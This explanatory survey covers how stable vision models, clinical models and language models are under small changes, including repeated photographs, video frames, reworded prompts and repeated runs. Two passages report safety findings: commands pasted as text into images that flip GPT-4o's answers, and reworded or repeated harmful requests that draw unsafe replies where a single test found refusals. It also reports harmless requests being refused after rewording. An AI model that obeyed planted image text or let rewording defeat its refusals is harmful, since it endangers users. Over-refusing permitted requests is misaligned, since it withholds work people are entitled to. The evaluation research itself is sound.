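In one set of text problems, each sentence is represented as a list of 30 numbers, and each box encloses the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The winning tool proved that the requirement holds throughout 418 of these boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may lie outside the box.

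### Software errors, rounding and hardware

Verification programs can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. One tool had 94 such cases and the winner had one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on the small vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. This may be a real advance, but the scoring cannot confirm it. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the people who set these problems had already removed any for which they could find a counterexample. ACT received ten penalties on other problem sets.

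A tester can reduce this risk by running two independently written tools and trying them on problems with known answers. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output proofs that can be checked separately.

Rounding is a further problem because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic. Computers round after nearly every step, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the problem's limits, so one tool could correctly prove a requirement while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within its limits, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of a standard program. They note that borderline cases could still give different results on another system. At least one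 tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its proofs when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Converting a network for other hardware can change it much more. Developers often store the parameters with fewer digits to fit the network on a small device, which changes the function it computes. Suppose the converted network's output differs from the original's by at most 0.01 throughout the neighbourhood. Each of the two outputs in the stability requirement can then be off by 0.01, so the difference between them can grow by 0.02. In the first example, the proven limit of 0.2 becomes 0.22, still within the tolerance of 0.3. A proven limit of 0.29 would become 0.31, which exceeds it.

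The figure of 0.01 needs its own proof, because comparing the two networks at the test points does not show how much they differ between those points. The competition's new format for stating problems makes such a proof possible by allowing requirements that involve more than one network. The alternative is to verify the converted network directly, with a tool that can handle its arithmetic.

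## Testing on video frames, repeated photographs and repeat scans

A certificate covers every input in its neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood only approximates how real images vary. When someone photographs the same object twice, the camera position, light, focus and file compression all change at once. Near-duplicates collected from the world contain these changes in the combinations that occur naturally, so a tester can use them to measure how often a model changes its answer in practice.

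### What artificial noise misses

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, checked whether training on artificial noise helps with real changes. They collected sets of nearly identical video frames and compared a classifier's accuracy on one frame from each set with its accuracy on the frame it classified worst. For an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 52.5%.

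Training a network on noisy, blurred or compressed images did not reduce its loss of accuracy on video frames, which suggests that artificial noise is a poor substitute for video. The network lost 15.6 points on the first collection. On a second collection, taken from YouTube, it lost 16.6 points and the ordinary network lost 13.2. A network trained to withstand worst-case pixel changes lost somewhat less, 12.4 and 10.4 points, but it started out much less accurate on the first collection. Shankar and colleagues put its advantage over models of similar accuracy at about 3 points.

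### Building a set of pairs

Shankar and colleagues picked a random frame from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames before it and ten after, about a third of a second each way. Even frames this close together can differ a lot if the camera or the object moves fast, so four trained reviewers looked at all 71,660 pairs. They rejected a pair if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, because people watching a sequence can miss large changes. They then went through the doubtful pairs together and kept only those that a strict majority judged similar.

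About 19% of the pairs failed the review. Without it, the measured drop in accuracy for one network would have been 1.8 points larger on the first collection and 1.1 points larger on the second. Most of the drop remained after the review.

Once people have confirmed the pairs, the tester runs the model on both inputs of each pair and computes

flip rate = number of pairs with different answers / number of pairs.

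For a model that outputs a number, the tester counts the pairs whose outputs differ by more than the tolerance. The tester also has to allow for variation between repeated runs. Pairs from the same video or patient are not independent, so the uncertainty in the result depends mainly on the number of videos or patients.

The flip rate can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and it gives a lower limit on the error rate. If both inputs in a pair have the same correct answer and the model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. A flip rate of 20% therefore means that the model is wrong on at least 10% of the inputs. A model that is wrong on 1% of the inputs can flip on at most 2% of the pairs.

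A model with a low flip rate can still make many errors, as the constant model shows, so testers should report accuracy alongside the flip rate. They can also add minimal pairs, which are nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. *VisualFLIP* (2026) builds such pairs by keeping the question fixed and changing the part of the image that determines the answer, with a manual check of every pair. These pairs matter for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested such models on altered versions of classic visual illusions, and many kept the same answer after the evidence in the image had changed.

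### One-pixel shifts and ImageNet-P

Moving an image by one pixel can change the label a convolutional network gives it, although researchers had expected these networks to tolerate small shifts because they apply the same filters everywhere in an image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested such shifts on 1,000 photographs. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it for the network, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. The label changed for 5% to 14% of the images on versions of three standard networks, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. In another, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, and the label changed for 11% to 29%.

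The higher figures are less relevant to ordinary use because the networks had not been trained on small pictures surrounded by black. Even 5% is large, though, given that people cannot see the change.

Azulay and Weiss trace the problem to subsampling, in which a network shrinks its internal image by keeping, for example, only every second value. If a filter responds strongly at a single even-numbered position, the network keeps that response. After a one-pixel shift, the response falls on an odd-numbered position and the network discards it. Training on randomly shifted images does not fix this, because it makes networks stable to shifts only on images very similar to typical training images.

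Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned such tests into a benchmark called ImageNet-P. Each of its sequences starts with a photograph and has more than 30 frames. In most sequences, every frame is a slightly altered copy of the previous one, so that the picture gradually slides, tilts or brightens. For m sequences of n frames, they calculate

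FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)],

where xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, j runs from 2 to n, and 1[…] is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. This is the flip rate as defined above, but Hendrycks and Dietterich call it the "flip probability". They use "flip rate" for its ratio to the flip probability of AlexNet, an older network. If AlexNet flips on 10% of pairs and a newer network on 3%, the newer network's "flip rate" in their sense is 30%.

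The result also depends on which frames are compared. Suppose a model changes its label once, halfway through a sequence of 31 frames. The label differs in only one of the 30 consecutive pairs, a flip rate of 3%, but about half the frames have a different label from the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare consecutive frames when the sequence has an order, and compare each frame with the original photograph when the frames are separate samples of noise.

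### Adjacent video frames

Shankar and colleagues tested 45 classifiers on their video frames, and the median drop in accuracy was 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other. Training on video frames made the networks more accurate, but the best one still fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first collection and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the second. Object detectors, which also have to locate an object, made mistakes about both its identity and its position.

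A drop of 15 points means that for at least 15% of the videos, the network labelled the chosen frame correctly and at least one of about 20 similar frames wrongly. This differs from the flip rate over single pairs of frames, which could be below 1% if each of those videos had just one mislabelled frame. The worst-frame drop is the right measure for a system that a single mislabelled frame can harm, while the flip rate is better for a system that can average over several frames.

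### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels and compared each answer with the answer for the original image. GPT-4o's answer changed for 8% of the shifts, and 19% of the images had at least one shift that changed the answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%.

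If flips occurred at random across images, eight shifts with an 8% chance of a flip each would have affected about 49% of the images. Only 19% were affected, so the flips cluster on certain images. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were far more likely to be right on images for which their answer never changed.

In their most dramatic result, at least one of the changes they tried altered GPT-4o's answer for 93% of the images. Nearly all of this effect comes from red text pasted over the image, with instructions such as "Answer 'No'". An image with a new instruction written on it is not really a near-duplicate, so the figure measures GPT-4o's vulnerability to hidden commands more than its stability.

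The sideways shifts are slightly artificial too, because pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) avoids this by letting part of the scene move out of view, as it would with a real camera, and tests shifts of a fraction of a pixel. A network designed to avoid the subsampling problem was less affected by both kinds of shift than several standard vision transformers.

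In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), Jung, Jeong and colleagues tested newer models on physics questions with pictures. They tried 15 changes per picture, each making it brighter or darker by about half a stop (a full stop doubles or halves the light).

| Model | Correct on original pictures | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
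| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are almost equally accurate, but Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on more than twice as many pictures, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. When Qwen and Gemma changed their answers, only about 30% of the new answers were right.

The table counts pictures that flipped at least once, so the flip rate for a single change of exposure may be lower. For GPT-5.5 it could be from 0.6%, if each affected picture flipped once in 15 tries, to 9.6%, if each flipped every time. Some of the flips may also be random variation between runs. Jung and colleagues removed the randomness from Qwen and Gemma, and all 1,040 outputs were the same when they repeated one of the experiments, but they did not do this for the two commercial models.

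Small changes in contrast, focus or rotation also changed Qwen's and Gemma's answers on 38% to 63% of medical images. Jung and colleagues tried up to 15 versions of each image to find one that got a different answer. They made all these changes by computer, as did Rosenfeld and colleagues, so neither study shows how often two real photographs would get different answers.

A model that passes such a test may still have been close to failing. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that a vision-language model's internal representations can shift substantially while its answer stays the same. Larger models were more accurate, but their representations shifted at least as much as those of smaller models.

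### Video in which the scene changes

Some models label every pixel of an image, for example as road, roof or tree. When the camera moves, a pixel that showed a roof may show a tree in the next frame, so its label should change. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 16% to 29% of pixels in drone video changed label between consecutive sampled frames, depending on the method.

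To see how much of this came from the camera's movement, the researchers used the camera's position and the scene's measured depth to match pixels that showed the same spot. For one method, this lowered the average rate of label changes across five scenes from 30.3% to 26.2%. Most of the changes remained, although matching errors could account for some of them.

In other videos, the correct answer changes over time. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) studies a surgical instrument passing through successive layers of tissue. It compares a model's label changes per minute with the changes between frames that clinicians labelled. The clinicians labelled only some frames, so their count leaves out any change that reversed before the next labelled frame. A somewhat higher count for the model therefore does not necessarily mean it made an error.

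Counting changes per minute makes small flip rates easier to judge. At 30 frames a second, a flip rate of 1% means 18 label changes a minute. *WASABI* (2026), a study of lane perception for cars, reports a flicker rate of 3.9% for lane-boundary labels. Post-processing the model's output reduced it to 2.7%.

### Repeat images of one patient

Clinics often take several images of a patient in one visit, which provides natural near-duplicates for testing a model. The disease cannot have progressed between images, so the correct answer should be the same as long as each image shows the relevant area. Researchers call agreement between the model's outputs on such images repeatability, or test-retest reliability.

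Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, measured repeatability on four tasks and trained several kinds of model for each. The table shows results for the ordinary two-class models, which give a score from 0 to 1.

| Task | Accuracy | Disagreement between images | 95% limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 95% | 5% | 0.27 |
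| Breast density | 84% | 22% | 0.58 |
| Retinopathy of prematurity (an eye disease of premature babies) | 81% | 31% | 0.88 |
| Cervical precancer | 73% | 23% | 0.68 |

One pair of images showed the same precancerous cervix on the same day. The model scored the first image 0.01, which means almost certainly normal, and the second 0.98.

The four tasks are not equally good tests. The knee data had only one image per visit, so Lemay and colleagues used a mirror image as the repeat, which makes the 5% weak evidence of how stable the models would be on a second X-ray. The eye models were tested on views of the eye that were missing from their training data, so part of the 31% may be due to distribution shift.

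### Limits of agreement and decision thresholds

Limits of agreement describe how far apart two measurements of the same thing are likely to be. The tester takes the difference between the two scores for each patient, then calculates

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences.

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between these limits. With a mean difference near zero, a limit of 0.68 means two scores for the same cervix can easily differ by half the scale. Lemay and colleagues mention a chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues that found limits of ±30%.

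A single pair of limits can hide large differences between patients. Suppose 1,000 people have two scans each. The differences between the model's two outputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 for the 900 people who are clearly healthy and 0.40 for the 100 whose condition is borderline. The limits are about ±0.25 for the whole group but ±0.78 for the borderline patients. If 40 people get a different decision from their second scan, all of them borderline, the flip rate is 4% overall but 40% among the borderline patients, for whom the model's advice matters most.

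Lemay and colleagues found the largest differences near the boundaries between classes. This is partly a result of averaging each patient's scores. Scores of 0.01 and 0.98 average 0.495, so a patient with a very large difference always appears in the middle of the scale, and a patient whose average is 0.05 cannot have a difference above 0.10. But averaging does not explain why they also found few patients near the boundaries with a difference close to zero. Their explanation is that training rewards confident predictions, so an uncertain model tends to switch from one class to the other instead of giving a score near 0.5.

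Flips also depend on the threshold that turns a score into a decision. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models*, tested models that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists do. They set the threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where the model caught as many melanomas as dermatologists did. Of 79 lesions that a clinic had photographed more than once, 24 (30%) scored above the threshold in one photograph and below it in another. With so few lesions, the true rate could plausibly be between 20% and 40%.

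Young and colleagues also rotated and flipped single photographs and altered their brightness and contrast. Across three test sets, the median change in the melanoma probability was 0.014. But in the set that included the repeated photographs, 16 of 101 lesions (16%) crossed the threshold after at least one of these changes. That is about half the rate for the real repeats, some of which probably differed more from each other than the altered copies did from the originals, because clinics photograph lesions from several angles and at several magnifications.

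A tester should therefore report the flip rate at the threshold clinicians will use, with a separate rate for patients whose scores are close to that threshold. The limits of agreement are still useful because they measure how far scores move, and a flip from 0.20 to 0.22 is a much smaller fault than one from 0.01 to 0.98.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the system had recorded, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the system labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

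| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
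| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the system treated the woman as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the system repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

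The NTSB gives three reasons why the system failed to predict her path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history each time her label changed, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Stable labels alone would not have solved this, because if the system had labelled her "other" throughout, it would have treated her as stationary until she was in front of the car.

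The NTSB names the human operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the changing labels, as the probable cause of the crash. It finds that she was distracted by her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their growing complacency, and attributes all three to a weak safety culture. It also lists the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle tests.

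Other design choices removed protection. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, and not to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

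The car was covering about 65 feet a second, so many successive views were not near-duplicates. But they all showed the same person, so the correct label never changed. Testers can count label changes for each tracked object in recorded drives without knowing what the object is, because a person does not turn into a vehicle. They also need to check how the rest of the system responds to each change, since a brief labeling error can have lasting effects if it erases the object's history.

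After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to the company, the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had also changed how the system combines data from its sensors, so this result does not show how much keeping the history alone would have helped.

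## Testing language models with reworded prompts

A language model replies in text to a written prompt. Testers usually have to write near-duplicate prompts themselves and check that they mean the same thing, whereas routine work with cameras and in clinics produces near-duplicates anyway.

### What replaces a small distance

A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, but the smallest change to a text is one character, which can matter a great deal. Adding one character to "Take 5 mg" gives "Take 50 mg", which is ten times the dose. A rewording can also share fewer words with the original question than a question with a different answer does, as the earlier questions about France show.

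Measuring distances between the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model does not solve this problem, because a nearby list may not correspond to any real sentence. Testers therefore use a set of changes to the prompt that should not affect the correct answer, instead of a small distance.

| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "fatigued" becomes "fatiuged" | The error produces a different word or number |
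| Layout | Options have the labels (1) to (4) instead of A to D | The scoring program still looks for a letter |
| Order of options | The third option moves to first place | An option refers to another, as in "both of the above" |
| Paraphrase | "Should I see a doctor?" becomes "Do I need to get this looked at?" | The new wording drops a detail or adds urgency |

Some of these neighbourhoods are small enough to test completely. Four options can appear in only 24 orders. A message of 500 characters has 499 places where a typist could swap two adjacent characters, and about 124,000 ways to choose two of them. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a question, so a paraphrase test can find failures but can't prove that there are none.

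When a test reorders the answer options, the tester has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters. A model that always answers "B" looks consistent by letter, but its answer changes whenever a different option moves into second place.

### Checking that paraphrases mean the same

A program can discard the worst paraphrases. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, filtered paraphrases this way to build a set of about 10,000 prompts. They kept a rewording only if a small language model scored its similarity in meaning to the original at 0.60 or more, on a scale where identical texts score 1. They also limited how many characters the two texts could share, to remove near-copies.

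A threshold of 0.60 is loose because adding "not" to a sentence often lowers this kind of score only slightly. People still have to check the rewordings, especially those that changed the model's answer.

Testers should not ask the model under test to reword the prompts, because its skill at rewording would affect the result. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, prepared all their rewordings in advance and sent the same texts to five models.

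### Repeated runs of the same prompt

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each word. At 0, the model always picks the word to which it assigns the highest probability, and at higher settings it picks less probable words more often.

Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical replies. Graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a difference that changes one word can change all the words after it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 prompts five times each at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%.

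A test of rewording therefore needs repeated runs of every wording, including the original:

1. Write the rewordings and check their meaning before seeing the model's answers.
2. Fix everything else, including the version of the model, the temperature and any standing instructions.
3. Run every wording the same number of times, in mixed order, so that a change in the service during the test does not affect only one of them.
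4. Score all the replies by the same method, without telling the scorer which wording produced which reply.
5. Calculate how often two runs of the same wording disagree, and how often runs of different wordings disagree.

The difference between the two rates in step 5 has a simple form. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p to wording A and probability q to wording B. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B with probability 2q(1 − q). A run of A disagrees with a run of B with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This exceeds the average disagreement within a wording by exactly

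(p − q)².

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under another, runs of the two wordings disagree 34% of the time. Two runs of the same wording already disagree 30% of the time on average, so only 4 points of this flip rate come from the change in wording. Those 4 points correspond to a 20-point drop in the probability of "yes", so a tester should report that probability for each wording as well as the flip rate.

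Some testers count the prompts for which at least one rewording changed the answer. With five rewordings, the answer has five chances to change, so a fair comparison requires running the original prompt five more times.

### The arithmetic of consistency

People phrase the same question in different ways, so it is useful to know how often a model is right in every wording. Its accuracy in each wording does not settle this. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of five wordings and gets 90 right every time:

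- If its errors coincide, it misses the same ten questions in every wording and gets 90% right in all five.
- If its errors are independent, it gets 0.9⁵, or 59%, right in all five.
- If its errors never overlap, each wording adds ten new failures, and it gets only 50% right in all five.

If a model has accuracy a on each of k wordings, the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording is at most a and at least 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that is negative. If errors are independent across wordings, the share is aᵏ. With 99% accuracy and five wordings, the maximum is 99%, independent errors give 95.1%, and the minimum is 95%. Requiring five correct answers therefore makes a small error rate almost five times as large, unless the errors fall on the same questions.

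All three models in the example have an average accuracy of 90%. To tell them apart, a reader needs the results for each question.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this kind of consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four closely related versions. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate the probability that a model would get all four versions right on four runs each, or sixteen correct answers in all. The measure is strict, since if a model gets a question right on five of its six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is only one in three.

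The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average rate of getting sixteen correct answers in a row was 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the five, was right on 95.6% of individual runs. If its runs had failed independently, it would have got all sixteen right about 49% of the time, but it did so 80.5% of the time. Most of the difference arises because repeated runs of the same question tended to fail together. All four runs of a question were correct 93.8% of the time, compared with the 84% expected from independent errors.

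The model's errors on the four versions of a question were close to independent. If they were fully independent, the model would pass all four versions 77.4% of the time (93.8% to the fourth power), only about 3 points below the actual result. A tester who sees this model pass one version therefore learns little about whether it will pass the next.

This measures more than sensitivity to wording, because some versions change a detail that changes the right answer, as in a contrast set, and others may be harder. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few failures. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half came from questions on which its answers varied.

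Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models got all sixteen answers right on 83% to 97% of the groups without pictures and 64% to 89% of the groups with pictures.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of reliability on everyday questions. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original versions right on a single try, below the best models' score. Nobody tested people on all four versions, so their consistency is unknown.

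Consistency also depended heavily on how much reasoning the model did before answering. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest reasoning setting to a low one, its accuracy on single tries fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its score for getting all sixteen answers right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A test at one reasoning setting is therefore weak evidence of how consistent a product will be if it uses another.

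### Changes of layout and rigid scoring

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported that changes to a prompt's layout could strongly affect a model's performance. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to layout. A layout that suited one model did not necessarily suit another, so comparing two models in a single arbitrary layout could favour either one. The paper's method, FormatSpread, tests a sample of plausible layouts and reports the range of performance instead of a single score.

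Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, objected that much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from the scoring. One common method searches the reply for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after the word "Answer". Another checks which option label the model rates most probable, without having it write a reply. If the expected answer is "C" and the model replies "the third one", a program looking for a letter marks the correct answer wrong. If one layout leads to more replies of this kind than another, the model appears sensitive to layout even though only the form of its answers has changed.

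Researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions for each set. They scored the replies with the usual rigid methods, where these existed, and also with a second language model acting as judge, given the question, the correct answer and the reply. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the 12 versions under rigid scoring, but only 0.5 points with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between rankings under different instructions from 0.30 to 0.92.

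The judge was not essential, as long as the scoring accepted every correct form of the answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises when two expressions are equal, and the rankings were as steady as with the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

Some sensitivity remained after better scoring. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each set, in all 12 versions. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect across the versions.

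| Set of questions | Same result in all 12 versions |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 88% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 86% |
| Elementary science facts (OpenbookQA) | 80% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 68% |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 66% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 52% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the version of the instructions has little effect. That is true of average accuracy, but individual answers can change while the average stays the same, as when a new version corrects three answers and makes three others wrong. A change on 27% of questions is a lot for someone who asks one question and acts on the answer.

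The true share of questions with changed answers may be higher, because a switch from one wrong option to another counts as consistent in this table. It may also be lower, because some of the changes may be run-to-run variation. The researchers relied on temperature 0 to keep the outputs fixed, which Larsen found is not always enough. With 50 questions per set, the figure for GPQA also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

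### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the way a patient writes affects the medical advice a language model gives. They took patient messages, some from an online forum and some written by GPT-4, and altered them in ways meant to preserve the medical facts. They asked four models for advice, three times per message. Another model recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

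The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice about managing at home changed than it did when the original message was re-run.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 |
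| Colourful, dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 |

Typing errors changed the advice but didn't clearly push it in either direction, since the figure of 1.0 is well within its margin of error. Writing in lower case mostly pushed the advice towards less care. Advice about whether to see a clinician changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points for the same seven alterations.

Gourabathina and colleagues rightly subtracted run-to-run variation, which many studies ignore, but they measured it only on the original messages. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, subtracting only the variation of wording A leaves 16 points instead of 4. A result above zero still means the wording had some effect, but the size of the result includes any extra variation between runs on the altered messages.

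The results for tone are harder to interpret than those for typing errors. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages, and a more dramatic description of a symptom can reasonably suggest a more serious illness. However, the advice shifted towards seeking less care, which a more serious illness would not explain. Llama-3-8B also recorded what the replies recommended, so some of the changes may come from misread replies, although the researchers checked its work by hand.

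They also tested diagnoses on about 1,300 exam-style cases. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the model saw the case as a written description or through a conversation. Extra spaces lowered it by 6.7 to 9.1 points. Every alteration they tried, including changing the patient's gender, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so part of the loss may have a cause common to all the altered cases.

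The four models, which include GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, are now old. In the 2026 test of difficult medical decisions described earlier, rewording changed the decisions of three leading models no more often than repeating the same prompt did. That test reworded the patients' values and did not add typing errors, so it does not show that newer models have overcome the problem.

### Refusals of harmful requests

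Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and usually test this by running each request once, in one wording. If the model refuses, a user can rephrase the request or try again.

Zhou and colleagues gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. A judge model classified each reply by whether it contained usable harmful content, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of replies. They also tested 250 harmless requests in the same way, to see whether rewording caused new refusals.

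| Model | Unsafe reply to the original wording | Unsafe reply to at least one wording | Harmless requests refused only after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18% |

No wording produced the most unsafe replies for every model, and most rewordings had little effect on a model's average rate of unsafe replies. But the wordings failed on partly different requests, so a tester who used only the original wording would have missed between 25% and 56% of the requests that produced at least one unsafe reply, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, 12.4% of requests produced an unsafe reply in at least one of the five wordings. That figure would have been about 26% if failures in the different wordings had been independent, and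 7% if they had occurred on the same requests.

Run-to-run variation does not explain these results, at least for the two models Zhou and colleagues checked for it. They ran the original wording five times at temperature 0, and the judge's safety label did not change for any of the 370 requests. Changes in meaning explain only a small part of the results. When they excluded rewordings that the judge marked as altering the intent, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

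Larsen found much more variation between runs. He tested four small models at four temperatures, with five runs at each, and labeled the replies as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed between runs for 5% to 12% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 13% to 24%.

The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. Larsen used three labels, so he counted changes between refusal and partial answer, which may make no difference to safety. Over all 20 runs, the label changed for an average of 25% of prompts, but this fell to 18% when he counted partial answers as compliance and to 11% when he counted them as refusals. His judge was also slightly random. For nine prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies and the judge didn't give them all the same label, so at least 9 of that model's 81 changes at temperature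 0 came from the judge.

Consistency also varies with the kind of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text got inconsistent labels, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 requests about self-harm got inconsistent labels. Larsen suggests that models are least consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

He also worked out how many runs a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of the 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, three runs on 95.1%, and ten on 97.8%. Matching the majority is a modest goal, however. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority result is a refusal, but someone who sends the request 20 times can expect one reply that is not.

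Finding rare failures takes many runs. If a model fails on 1% of runs, three runs have a 3% chance of including a failure and 100 runs have a 63% chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) ran about 90 safety prompts up to 100 times each on four models. As expected, every model had fewer failure-free prompts than in a test with three runs.

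Broadwater's results also show that the gap between two models can change with the definition of failure. At temperature 0, a small Gemma model gave harmful replies on 5.4% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B on 1.3%. Counting every reply that should have been a refusal but was not raises these figures to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting incoherent text as well leaves Gemma at 19.5% but raises GPT-OSS-20B to 7.8%. Across the three definitions, Gemma's failure rate ranges from 2.5 to 11 times that of GPT-OSS-20B.

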